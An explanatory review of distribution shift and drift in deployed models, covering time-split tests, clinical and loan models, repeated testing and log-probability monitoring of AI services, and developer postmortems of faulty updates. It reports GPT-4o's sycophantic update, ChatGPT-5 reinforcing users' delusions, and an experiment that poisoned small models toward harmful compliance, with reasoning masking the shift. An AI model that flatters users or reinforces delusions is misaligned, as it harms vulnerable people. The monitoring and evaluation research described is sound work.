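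On a second task, sorting scientific papers into seven subjects, most models lost only about 3 points out of 100 in AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (50% is guessing). This small drop probably understates the effect of time, because a pretrained text encoder, in most cases RoBERTa from 2019, first processed each paper's text. A classifier trained on papers up to 2005 therefore relied on an encoder that had already learned the vocabulary of later years.

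Whether the yearbook result is an input shift or a concept shift depends on which features the model uses. The correct label for a given portrait never changes, so for whole images this is an input shift. But if a network relies mainly on hairstyles, and men start wearing their hair long, the same hairstyle can now go with a different label, which is a concept shift.

### Stale models and harder test data

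A fall in the score does not have to mean that the model is out of date, because the later cases may be harder for any model. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, separate the two by comparing the old model with one trained on the test period itself:

g(t, τ) = A(t, τ) / A(τ, τ)

where A(t, τ) is the accuracy on period τ of a model trained on period t. For yearbook models trained around 1970, accuracy was about 99% on their own period and 77% on later years, which looks like a serious failure to keep up. However, the old model retained about 90% of the accuracy of the retrained ones. The retrained models must therefore have scored about 86%, which means that roughly 13 of the 22 points came from harder pictures and 9 from the model's age. "Harder" here means harder for this kind of model with one year's training data, so a better model might have found the later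 pictures easy.

Another approach is to keep the test year fixed and vary the training year. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, a study of public hospitals in Hong Kong, tested every model on predicting deaths among patients admitted in 2018. The model trained on 2008 data had an AUROC of 0.852, compared with 0.878 for the one trained on 2017 data, so using data nine years older lowered the AUROC by less than 0.03. The model trained on 2013 data did best, at 0.881, which shows that newer training data did not always help.

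For language models, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, trained a separate small model on each year of web text and measured its excess loss:

ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

The excess error is the prediction error of a model trained on text from year s and tested on text from year t, minus the error of a model trained and tested on text from year t. It grew smoothly with the gap between the two years, and it was larger when the test text came from after the training year than when it came from before. Since deployed models always run on data from after their training period, a test on older data is likely to underestimate their error.

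Thomas and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on dated questions. It scored higher on later questions in a news benchmark but lower on later questions in a task about scientific citations. The news questions end in 2020 and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in 2026, so the news results don't measure how the model's performance changes as it ages. They do show that a benchmark score depends on the dates of the questions, even for a single model.

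Scores also become worse predictors of later scores as they age. Thomas and colleagues used one year's scores to predict those of later years for 19 open models on 12 datasets, and the errors grew steadily with the gap. Predicting next year's score from the latest year alone, instead of from the average of all past years, cut the average error by about a third. On the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, the error in predicting next month's score was more than twice as large when the evaluation was 12 months old as when it was 1 month old. These results are practical counterparts of the earlier theory about how much old data to average.

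Better predictions don't always lead to better choices between models. With annual data, methods that took time into account roughly halved the share of choices that were more than two accuracy points worse than the best available model. With monthly data, using the latest score reduced prediction error by about a fifth but did not improve the choice of model. Much of the error was common to all the models, so removing it did not change their ranking.

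### Prompts from later months, other users and other regions

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, applied the idea to chatbots. Their framework, LENS, uses WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI models from April 2023 to May 2024. They kept the first prompt and response from about 479,000 English conversations and divided them in three ways:

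- by time, into 12 equal blocks that they call months;
- by user group, according to how early people joined and how many prompts they sent per day, with internet addresses standing in for individuals;
- by region, with nine places such as California, Paris and Tokyo.

They used these to build 192 pairs of training and test data. For each pair, they trained one model on prompts and responses from one month range, group or region and tested it on prompts from another. They trained a second model, the "oracle", from the same base model on the same amount of data, but this data came from the test setting and included none of the test prompts. GPT-4o judged which model's response was better on 100 prompts per pair. Seegmiller and Preum did this with three base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, which gave 57,600 comparisons.

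MAUVE was the most discriminating of several statistics used to measure the difference between training and test prompts. It compares how two sets of texts are distributed in a model's internal representation. Scores run from 0 to 1, and a higher score means the sets are more similar. Random samples of WildChat scored 0.96 against each other.

| What differed | Pairs | MAUVE | Lost to oracle | Tied | Beat oracle |
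|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 16% | 37% |
| User group | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 9% | 2% |
| Region | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 9% | 1% |

The abstract describes the result as "large performance drops (73% average loss)". The 73% is the average share of comparisons lost, not the size of the drop in quality. A model can lose nearly every comparison by a small margin, and the study does not report the margins.

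The models with older data did modestly worse, losing about 54% of comparisons, excluding ties. Losses and prompt differences both tended to grow with the lag. But the design dilutes the effect of time, because the oracle's data included the older months. In one example, a model trained on months 0 to 3 was compared with an oracle trained on months 0 to 7, so about half of the oracle's data came from the same months as the older model's. The older model lost 53% of comparisons and won 30%.

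The losses between user groups and regions are much larger. Better training data in some regions cannot explain them, because each region's model was tested on prompts from its own region and from others, and the local model nearly always did best. Repeat users may have helped the local model, however. Seegmiller and Preum noticed that heavy users sent many variations of the same template, and their sample prompts from Massachusetts and Pennsylvania include requests for very specific stories about a television series and college football. If a few people supplied many of a region's prompts, the local model may have trained on earlier requests from the same people who wrote the test prompts. Language may also account for some of the regional difference, since one of the "English" prompts from Paris is in French.

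The measured shift predicted the loss poorly. Prompts differed less between user groups than between months, yet the loss rate was twice as high between user groups. A company that monitors only a similarity score could therefore miss the more damaging change.

Seegmiller and Preum classify all of this as input shift, which is mostly right because the same judge applied the same standard throughout. But the training responses may have changed along with the prompts over time. WildChat contains responses from various OpenAI models, so an oracle trained on later data may have learned from better answers as well as newer questions.

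### Hospital predictions before and after a shift

A model that predicts which children in an emergency department will need a hospital bed is a clear example of ageing. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* replayed hospital records from 2019 to 2024 to compare a frozen version of the model with versions retrained at various intervals.

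The frozen model's AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.799. Its daily bed error, the gap between the predicted and actual number of beds needed, rose from 2.73 to 10.6. With weekly retraining, AUROC fell by only 0.013, to 0.838, and the bed error improved from 2.47 to 1.78. The retrained model was never more than a week old but still had about a quarter of the frozen model's AUROC loss, so some of the decline probably came from later cases being harder to predict. Monthly retraining was not significantly worse than weekly on bed error.

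Both kinds of shift may have contributed. The mix of patients changed more from January 2022 onward, and after 2022 the frozen model increasingly underestimated admissions among children it rated as high-risk. This underestimation could mean that doctors had become more willing to admit similar children (concept shift), or that the children had become sicker in ways the model's inputs did not capture.

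A model's ranking of patients can also improve while its calibration worsens. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 30% of the patients to whom it gives a 30% risk are admitted. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, a frozen model's AUROC rose from 0.860 in the training data to an average of 0.875 over the next six years, while its daily bed error rose from 0.04 to 7.42. If every patient's chance of admission rises together, the model still ranks patients correctly but predicts too few beds. The 0.04 is artificially low because it was measured on the training data, but an error of seven beds a day is still a problem for a hospital that plans its beds from the forecast.

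Studies in working hospitals have found smaller changes. *From prediction to practice* describes a 13-month silent test, in which a model predicted missed MRI appointments on live data before the hospital tried acting on its predictions. AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.61. The drop was at least partly due to a shift in inputs, as prostate scans grew from 2–3% of appointments to 5%. The model's most useful predictor, a missing reason for the appointment, also became rarer, perhaps only because staff were filling in the form more often. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* found relatively minor drift from 2016 to 2019 in a risk algorithm that the US Veterans Health Administration uses nationwide. It treated the pandemic separately, as a period of sudden change.

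### Recalibration and retraining

When a model has drifted, its owner can recalibrate or retrain it. Recalibration corrects the model's probabilities without changing the model itself. If 15% of the borrowers rated at 10% risk now default, recalibration changes their rating to 15%. This takes little work, but it cannot correct the ranking, so a borrower wrongly rated safer than another is still rated safer. Retraining makes the model learn the relation between inputs and outcomes again, which can change both the probabilities and the ranking.

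Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, compared these options on 1.35 million loans issued between 2007 and 2018. They trained a model on loans from before 2010 and tested it in nine annual windows. For each year they recorded AUROC (A_t) and calibration error (C_t), which is the average gap between predicted and observed default rates. They then measured how much the two moved from year to year:

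V = 1/(T − 1) × Σ (|A_t − A_{t−1}| + |C_t − C_{t−1}|)

where T is the number of windows and the sum starts with the second. The owner has four options each year. Doing nothing costs 0, recalibrating 1, retraining 5 and doing both 6. The ratio of five to one is an assumption about computing, checking and approval costs. One of their policies chooses between the options by combining the change in borrowers' characteristics with the model's results:

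1. If the borrowers have changed little, do nothing.
2. If they have changed moderately, recalibrate, but only if calibration error is above an alarm level.
3. If they have changed a lot, retrain, and also recalibrate if either measure has passed its alarm level.

Rahman and Tabassum tried 69 pairs of thresholds for "moderately" and "a lot", which produced 23 distinct policies, and plotted each policy's cost against its volatility. They picked the policy on the trade-off curve that had the lowest volatility at a cost of 15 or less.

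| Policy | Average AUROC | Average calibration error | Volatility V | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.042 | 9 |
| Retrain every year | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 45 |
| Selective, cheapest | 0.641 | 0.026 | 0.035 | 11 |
| Selective, chosen | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.029 | 12 |

The chosen policy retrained once and recalibrated twice. It kept more than half of the ranking improvement from yearly retraining for about a quarter of the cost. At the study's prices, these updates cost 7. The total of 12 also includes 5 for the initial training, which the study does not charge to the never-update policy. The saving does not depend much on the assumed price ratio. If retraining cost only twice as much as recalibration, the chosen policy would cost 6 and yearly retraining 18, a saving of two thirds. The calculation leaves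 out what a lender loses by ranking borrowers less well.

Rahman and Tabassum conclude that a little retraining can greatly reduce volatility, but that reducing it further takes much more. Low volatility is a questionable goal, however, since a model that performs equally badly every year has no volatility. Compared with the selective policy that updated the model least, the policy they chose added one recalibration and had 18% lower volatility, but its average calibration error was 0.032 rather than 0.026. Many lenders would prefer the policy with fewer updates.

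The comparison between policies is also weaker than it looks in the table. Rahman and Tabassum chose the thresholds using the same nine years of data on which they report the results, which a real lender could not do. The policies' uncertainty ranges for volatility overlap. The rule also does nothing when borrowers look the same as before, so it would miss a pure concept shift, even though the lender's own records of defaults would reveal the problem. The static model was trained on only two and a half years of lending, so retraining may have helped by adding more data as well as newer data.

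Results from surgery mostly support the distinction between the two repairs. *Emerging algorithmic bias* followed three models from 2014 to 2023 and recalibrated each when monitoring showed a need. This stabilised the calibration of the models for death and pneumonia but did not restore their accuracy. For the hospital readmission model, six recalibrations restored both calibration and accuracy. Recalibration can improve accuracy when accuracy depends on a fixed cut-off, because correcting the probabilities changes which patients fall above it.

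Accuracy after retraining can also depend on which data is used. With a fixed budget for labelling software vulnerabilities, Thomas and colleagues found that labelling only examples from the latest year, instead of examples from all earlier years, raised accuracy in the following year by 2.6 points on average. They do not recommend discarding old data in general. When they trained models from scratch, using only the last five years of web text usually improved predictions of the following year's biomedical papers from PubMed but brought no clear advantage on papers from arXiv.

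### What recorded data leave out

Most of these tests use records of events that the tested model did not influence. The veterans' algorithm may be an exception, because the health service was already using it. In the loan study, the data cover only loans that a lender granted. A different model would have approved some of the rejected applicants, and nobody knows whether they would have repaid. Borrowers also could not react to the model by changing their applications. Tests on such records therefore leave out the feedback that Perdomo and colleagues describe, and a model that looks stable in them could still change the data it receives once in use.

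The same applies to LENS. Users had sent its prompts to OpenAI's models, and the tested models answered only the first message of each conversation. Someone who got a poor answer from a smaller model might have rephrased the question, given up or learned to ask differently next time. Replaying whole conversations would bring the test closer to real use, but the users' later messages would still be replies to a different model.

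Data can also change because of how it is collected, even if what it describes stays the same. Thomas and colleagues found the sharpest yearly changes in the topics of their web text in 2017, when Common Crawl, the archive that supplied it, began covering many more sites. A model tested on text from before and after that date would be given different text even if nobody had changed how they write. Time-split tests cannot separate such causes because they combine every change between the two dates. Subbaswamy and colleagues' method can vary one condition at a time. An evaluator specifies what may change, such as how often doctors order a test, and what must stay fixed, such as patients' ages. The method then searches existing data for the subgroup of a chosen size on which the model does worst. It can thus examine a change that has not happened yet, but the result is a worst case and does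 not indicate how likely that change is.

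## Repeated tests and incident reports on AI services that are updated

Time-split tests freeze a model and change the data. To find out whether a provider has changed the model, researchers do the reverse and send the same inputs to the same named service on different dates. If the inputs and the scoring stay the same, the change in the average score is

J_2 − J_1 = Σ_x p(x) Σ_y [π_2(y | x) − π_1(y | x)] u(x, y)

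where π_1 and π_2 are the probabilities of each response on the two dates. Only a model update can make this anything other than zero. In practice, researchers have to estimate it from a limited number of responses, which vary by chance. They also often use another language model as the grader, and that model may have changed too.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

The best-known comparison of this kind is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compares the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The paper's first version reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%. But every number in that test was prime, so a model that gave the same answer every time would have scored 100% if that answer was "prime" and zero if it was "composite" (not prime). In the revised version, which used 500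 primes and 500 composite numbers, accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%.

The two results are consistent. In June, GPT-4 called almost every number composite, so it got 2.4% of the primes and 99.8% of the composites right, an average of 51.1%. If it got 97.6% of the primes right in March, it must have got about 70% of the composites right to average 84.0%. The 95-point fall on the primes therefore came largely from a change in the answer GPT-4 tended to give. The 33-point fall on the balanced set is a fairer measure, and it is still serious because giving the same answer every time would score 50%.

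Most of the drop came from how GPT-4 handled the instruction to think step by step. The March version wrote out its steps, averaging 638 characters per response, while the June version averaged 3.9 characters, about the length of "[No]". When Chen and colleagues removed the instruction, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, a gap of only 8.6 points. GPT-3.5 improved from 49.6% to 76.2% on the same numbers with the instruction included. In March it had tended to answer "No" first and work out the correct answer afterwards.

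Formatting also caused problems in generated code. *Test Before You Deploy* recounts that the share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, and Chen and colleagues found more formatting mistakes in the June code. A person can delete a stray line from a program, but a company whose software runs the output automatically cannot rely on someone doing so.

The March and June models were separately dated versions that OpenAI offered side by side, so the study does not document a silent update. Changes this large are also not typical. Chen and colleagues chose their tasks to show that substantial drift exists, and they mention an earlier project, ChatLog, which found that most changes on common benchmarks were below 5%. *Changing Tunes* put 200 political questions to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI every week for 36 weeks. The answers moved to the right and became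 more hedged, often when a new version came out, but the changes were small overall.

### How small a change a test can detect

An unchanged model can score differently on two runs. *Test Before You Deploy* describes a database function, written by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, that passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. The paper suggests that the provider had changed its infrastructure. But each prompt had only three to five runs, and some prompts passed on one run and failed on another. An unchanged model that passes 80% of the time has about a one-in-four chance of passing all four runs one day and failing at least one of four the next.

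Larger tests have the same problem to a lesser degree. Suppose the online shop's assistant gets 88% of questions right, and the shop wants an 80% chance of noticing a fall, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If it asks a different set of 100 questions on each date, accuracy would have to fall by about 15 points. To notice a fall of 3 points, it would need about 2,000 questions on each date. If it asks the same questions both times and only 6% of the answers change between right and wrong, it would need about 500.

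Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, reviewed studies of drift in deployed models and found that none of them stated how small a change it could have detected. The study by Chen and colleagues came closest, because it also measured how often a single version changed its answer on a repeat run: 2.8% in one case and 7.0% in the other. Kaplan proposes four additions to any such test:

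- a null test, which compares two samples from the same model and should find no difference;
- known doses, in which researchers deliberately change a model by different amounts and see which changes the test detects;
- an estimate of how much of the noise comes from the model and how much from the grader;
- when a test finds no change, a limit on how large a change it could have missed.

To test known doses of harmful data, Kaplan further trained two small open models on medical advice, part of which was subtly harmful. As the harmful share rose, Llama 3.1 8B shifted steadily towards self-interested answers and compliance with harmful requests. Qwen3.5-9B, which reasons before it answers, behaved like a model trained only on correct advice even when 75% of its training advice was harmful, and the shift appeared only at 90%. When Kaplan switched off the reasoning, the same trained model's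 answers shifted steadily with the harmful share.

A company that always tests with reasoning on could therefore miss a change that appears when customers turn it off to save money. Kaplan induced this drift in small models, so it may not resemble what a provider's ordinary updates do. Still, the reasoning setting belongs in the record of any repeated test. So do separate scores for each type of behaviour, because in Kaplan's preliminary run the overall score did not move although two of its seven parts shifted clearly.

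### ChatGPT-5 in August and October 2025

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested how ChatGPT responds to users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. Another language model, Kimi K2, played the user for 20 turns. GPT-5 graded each reply for four negative behaviours, such as flattery and reinforcing a delusion, and four positive ones, such as disagreeing and suggesting outside help. It scored each instance from 1 to 3 by strength.

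To measure change over time, Kirgis and colleagues used 14 opening prompts from an existing benchmark, SpiralBench, whose creator had tested the same services in mid-August. They ran their own tests in early October. Both sets of tests used the API, the interface through which software sends requests to a model. In August, ChatGPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much negative as positive behaviour. In October, it showed more positive than negative behaviour, by a similar factor. An older model, ChatGPT-4o, behaved much the same on both dates, so a change in the simulated user or the grader is less likely to have caused the reversal.

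The size of the reversal is less certain than its direction. Two research assistants also graded the October conversations and gave ChatGPT-5 average scores of 5.05 for positive behaviour and 1.95 for negative, a ratio of about 2.6 to 1. There are no human grades for the August conversations to compare with these. Fourteen prompts is also a small sample, and the two assistants agreed only moderately.

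Kirgis and colleagues stress that the service's name, "gpt-5-chat-latest", had not changed. But OpenAI's documentation describes this name as pointing to whichever GPT-5 version ChatGPT currently uses. Anyone who tests a name like this, called an alias, on two dates may be testing two different models.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on 27 October, describes an update that likely explains the reversal. On 3 October, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. On a new set of difficult conversations in which users showed signs of psychosis, mania or delusions, the share of responses that complied with OpenAI's policies rose from 27.3% for the August version to 92.6% for the updated one. Kirgis and colleagues do not attribute their result to this update, but its timing and the behaviour it targeted are consistent with what they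 found.

If that is the cause, the reversal was an intended improvement. OpenAI built the new test around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the August score was bound to be low, and any different model might have shown some of the increase. After the update, accuracy on a test of short factual questions fell slightly, from 46% to 44%. Whether the model improved or got worse hardly matters for a company that relied on an audit from August, because its customers were no longer using the audited model.

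API results can also differ from what people see on the ChatGPT website. In the October tests, ChatGPT-4o's negative behaviour scored 12.70 through the API and 7.40 on the website, and the website version suggested outside help about 40 times as often. A researcher who repeats a test through the API every month could therefore miss a change to the website's filters or system prompt.

### When the grader changes

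The formula at the start of this section keeps u fixed. But if a language model does the grading, a change in that model changes u, so an unchanged assistant can appear to improve or decline. Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, reports that a grader with a fixed, dated name, "gpt-4o-2024-08-06", gave opposite results in May and June 2026.

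In Liu's experiment, a program learns which of 11 prompt openings to use, such as an instruction to solve the task step by step. In each round it picks an opening at random, favouring those with higher weights. A second model answers a task with that opening and with a standard one, and GPT-4o judges which answer is better. The program raises the opening's weight after a win and lowers it after a loss. Liu trained the program on one kind of task (A) and then another (B), and compared the final weights with those from training on B alone:

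γ = ‖w_{A→B} − w_B‖ / ‖w_B‖

A γ of 0 means that the earlier training on A left no trace. Liu treats values above 0.5 as a strong effect.

In May, eight runs gave an average γ of 1.176, with values from 0.74 to 1.74, when the program moved from text tasks to descriptions of visual ones. In June, eight runs of the same procedure all gave exactly 0. A paper would have concluded that the grader's preferences carry over from one kind of task to another either strongly or not at all, depending on which month's runs it used.

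Liu attributes the difference to a silent update of GPT-4o, but the evidence for this is weak. All 16 runs accessed GPT-4o through a third-party proxy. On 27 June, Liu repeated the test through a different service with the same model name and found strong effects again (averages of 0.986 and 1.170 for the two directions). The exact zeros are also suspicious because the program picks its openings at random, so two training histories should almost never end with identical weights unless the weights had stopped changing. That could happen if the proxy stopped returning usable judgments. The case is better evidence that a measurement can fail while the model name stays the same than that OpenAI changed the model.

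The shop can guard against either problem by saving some of its assistant's spring answers and having the grader score them again in autumn. If the scores differ, the grader or the route to it has changed. Liu cites a method by Li that uses saved answers in this way and correctly identified whether the system or the grader had drifted in all 240 test cases.

### Monitoring with log-probabilities

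Testing a service on two dates leaves everything in between unobserved, and running a benchmark every hour is expensive. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, developed a cheap alternative. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each token it calculates a probability for every token it could produce. Some services return the logarithms of the highest of these probabilities. They vary slightly between identical requests, because of differences in hardware and in the other requests that a server handles at the same time, so a single comparison is not enough. The method has five steps:

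1. Send the prompt "x" and ask for one token of output, together with the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. Repeat this N times.
2. Do the same on a later date.
3. List every token that appears in either batch. If a token is missing from one response, give it the lowest log-probability in that response, since its true value cannot be higher.
4. Average each token's log-probability within each batch, and calculate the distance S = (1/n) Σ_i |ā_i − b̄_i|, where n is the number of tokens on the list and ā_i and b̄_i are the two averages for token i.
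5. Shuffle all 2N responses, split them at random into two groups of N and calculate S again. Do this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which S is at least as large as the original value.

Suppose three tokens have averages of −0.3, −1.6 and −3.5 in the first batch and −0.5, −1.2 and −3.0 in the second. The differences are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5, so S is about 0.37. If only 3 of 1,000 shuffles produce a distance at least that large, the p-value is 0.003, and chance is a poor explanation for the difference between the batches.

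Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 slightly altered versions of five open models. It distinguished altered models from the originals with an AUROC of 0.915, compared with 0.878 for repeating 100 algebra questions and 0.670 for comparing the text of longer responses. The uncertainty ranges of the first two scores overlap, so the method's clearest advantage is cost. At GPT-4.1's prices, using it for hourly monitoring would cost about $0.14 a year per service, compared with $332 for the algebra questions.

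They then monitored 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. An endpoint here is one model as served by one provider. They found 37 likely changes on 29 endpoints, or about one per endpoint every 14 months.

For these alarms, Chauvin and colleagues compared each group of 24 hourly responses with the group before it. They counted a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above that endpoint's recent average. An S of 1.0 means that token probabilities had typically changed by a factor of about 2.7, so the count leaves out subtler changes. They did not use the p-value here. With 24 tests a day on each of 189 endpoints, a 5% threshold would produce more than 200 false alarms daily. Nobody confirmed the 37 changes they counted. They had asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, but two did not reply and two would not share details.

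Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. This is only partly because most of the monitored endpoints served such models. OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure, where the other three changes occurred, had 0.27 changes per endpoint per year, compared with 1.08 at the remaining seven providers, where all 34 occurred. A company hosting an open-weight model can still change the precision of its calculations or the software that runs it.

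A detected change need not be harmful. The method checks one token after a meaningless prompt, and it detects new hardware as readily as new weights. In one case, on the hosting service Chutes, the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, which Chauvin and colleagues think was a superficial change in how the service converts numbers into text. A detected change could equally be an improvement, as OpenAI's October update probably was. After an alarm, the shop can find out whether its assistant has become worse only by running its own test on refunds and parcels.

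The absence of an alarm is weak evidence, too, that a service hasn't changed. The prompt "x" would never trigger a filter that acts only on medical questions, so the test would miss the addition of such a filter. The method also needs log-probabilities, and only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them.

Two later methods work without them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) looks for prompts after which two tokens are almost equally likely, so that a tiny change in the model can alter which one it outputs, and tests this approach on 131 endpoints. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) sends the same set of prompts to every service and combines the evidence over time using e-values. An e-value starts at 1 and tends to grow only if the service has changed. If nothing has changed, the chance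 that it will ever reach 20 is at most 5%, however often the monitor checks. This avoids the many false alarms that come from computing a p-value every hour.

### Whether outsiders can tell which version they are using

If the shop detects a change, it would next look up what the provider changed and whether the published safety tests still apply. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined whether customers can do this. Their Silent Updates Scorecard has 29 questions about public documentation, including version names, change logs and safety evaluations. They applied it to nine companies that offer their own models through an API. The average score was 16.4 out of 37 points (44.4%), and scores ranged from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI.

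None of the nine companies gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests is the one described in the company's published evaluation, although all nine use dated or numbered version names and seven publish numerical safety results. OpenAI's report on GPT-5, for example, gives results for "gpt-5-main" and "gpt-5-thinking", while its API offers "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and the report does not state which dated version produced the results. Anthropic comes closest, because it names a fixed version that customers can also request. Customers still have to trust that the weights, system prompt and filters behind that name are the ones Anthropic evaluated.

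Some of the aliases in the sample changed often. DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat" pointed to a succession of models over ten releases in 19 months. DeepSeek documented these in its release notes, so a careful customer could have followed them. Abraham and Bucknall found that most companies reliably announce new models and prices but are much less consistent about announcing changes in how existing models behave. Only two of the nine companies point out changes relevant to safety.

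Better records are technically possible. Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, identifies each version by a hash, a code calculated from its contents. A customer who records the hash can later request exactly the same version. Of the seven hosting companies in the study, only Together AI states the numerical precision at which it runs each model.

The scorecard measures disclosure, so a low score does not mean a company changes its models often. One person scored every company and a co-author checked each score against the evidence, but nobody independently scored the companies a second time. The finding that no company offers a verifiable link is more certain than the ranking, because a single counterexample would disprove it and the researchers looked for one and found none.

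Independent testing could fill some of the gap, but six of the nine companies have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could be read as restricting it. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for good-faith testing. They also want companies to log every change to system prompts, filters and routing, to update their documentation when behaviour drifts beyond a set limit, and to repeat the full evaluation after a large change in capabilities or refusals. Their numerical limits are only illustrations, and they think companies might tune their models to whatever test the rules use.

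### Developers' accounts of faulty updates

Outside tests can detect a change, but usually only the developer can explain it. Three developer reports describe seven faulty changes in detail: OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (covering August and September 2025), and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (covering March and April 2026).

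| Change | Period | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | 24–29 April 2025 | Flattery, and encouragement of doubts, anger and impulsive actions |
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August – 16 September 2025 | Worse responses, repeatedly for some users and never for others |
| Faulty server setting | 25 August – 2 September 2025 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code |
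| Compiler fault | Late August – 12 September 2025 | Lower-quality responses |
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March – 7 April 2026 | A coding assistant that seemed less intelligent |
| Deletion of earlier reasoning | 26 March – 10 April 2026 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tools |
| Word limits in the system prompt | 16–20 April 2026 | Worse code |

#### The GPT-4o update

The April 2025 update combined several training changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them.

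The update did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive user results. A trial that measures approval is poorly suited to detecting sycophancy, since a flattering model may well get more approval. OpenAI recognised the problem from early use and user feedback during the first weekend. It changed the system prompt on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

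#### Three serving faults at Anthropic

The faults of August 2025 were in the systems that run Claude, Anthropic's family of models. The first fault sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs, and initially affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic between servers made the fault much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Once a user's request had gone to a wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too, which explains why some people had persistent trouble while others saw none.

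The second fault was a wrong setting that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. The third was in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. In December 2024, Anthropic had added a workaround for a problem that sometimes removed the most likely token from consideration. In August it fixed what it thought was the cause and took out the workaround, which exposed the deeper compiler fault. The same prompt could then succeed on one request and fail on the next.

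Anthropic checks such changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and by releasing them to a small group first. Anthropic writes that its evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Users began complaining in early August, but the complaints at first looked like normal variation. Late in the month they became more frequent, and Anthropic opened an investigation.

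Hourly monitoring with a single prompt would probably also have missed the routing fault at first. When 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, a day's 24 test requests have only about an 18% chance of including a misrouted one.

#### Claude Code in 2026

The three changes in spring 2026 affected Claude Code and related products. Anthropic found no fault in the API, so a researcher who tested the same models through the API would have seen nothing wrong.

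Anthropic made the first change deliberately and announced it inside the product. Long reasoning sometimes made Claude Code appear frozen, so Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. In its own tests, medium effort had slightly reduced intelligence and made waits much shorter. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the effort setting easier to see, but most users stayed on medium, and it restored high as the default after about five weeks.

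The second change was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a programming error, it deleted the reasoning again at every later turn, so Claude kept working without a record of why it had made earlier choices. The change had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. The error affected only sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments hid it during internal testing. Anthropic needed more than a week to confirm the cause. Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer, and Claude Opus 4.7 found the error but Opus 4.6 did not.

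The third change was an instruction to write no more than 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, no more than 100 words in a final response. Several weeks of internal testing found no decline. After complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. By the calculation above, reliably detecting a drop of about that size takes hundreds of paired questions, even if the test contains the right kind of question.

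Anthropic says that users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples made it possible to find these problems. InfoQ (2026) reports that one user, Stella Laurenzo, published an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files. Laurenzo found that Claude had moved from researching a problem first towards editing code straight away, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Session files come from real work, so the tasks may have changed along with the model, and Anthropic's report does not confirm every claim in the analysis. But the symptoms closely match the faults Anthropic described.

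All seven faults got past the developers' checks, and user complaints helped uncover nearly all of them. This does not show that such checks usually fail, because companies write reports about faults that reached many people and rarely about those they caught before release or that nobody noticed. The reports are also the developers' own accounts. Anthropic's statement that it never lowers quality because of high demand may well be true, but given the scorecard results, outsiders cannot check it.

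#### Changes that build up slowly

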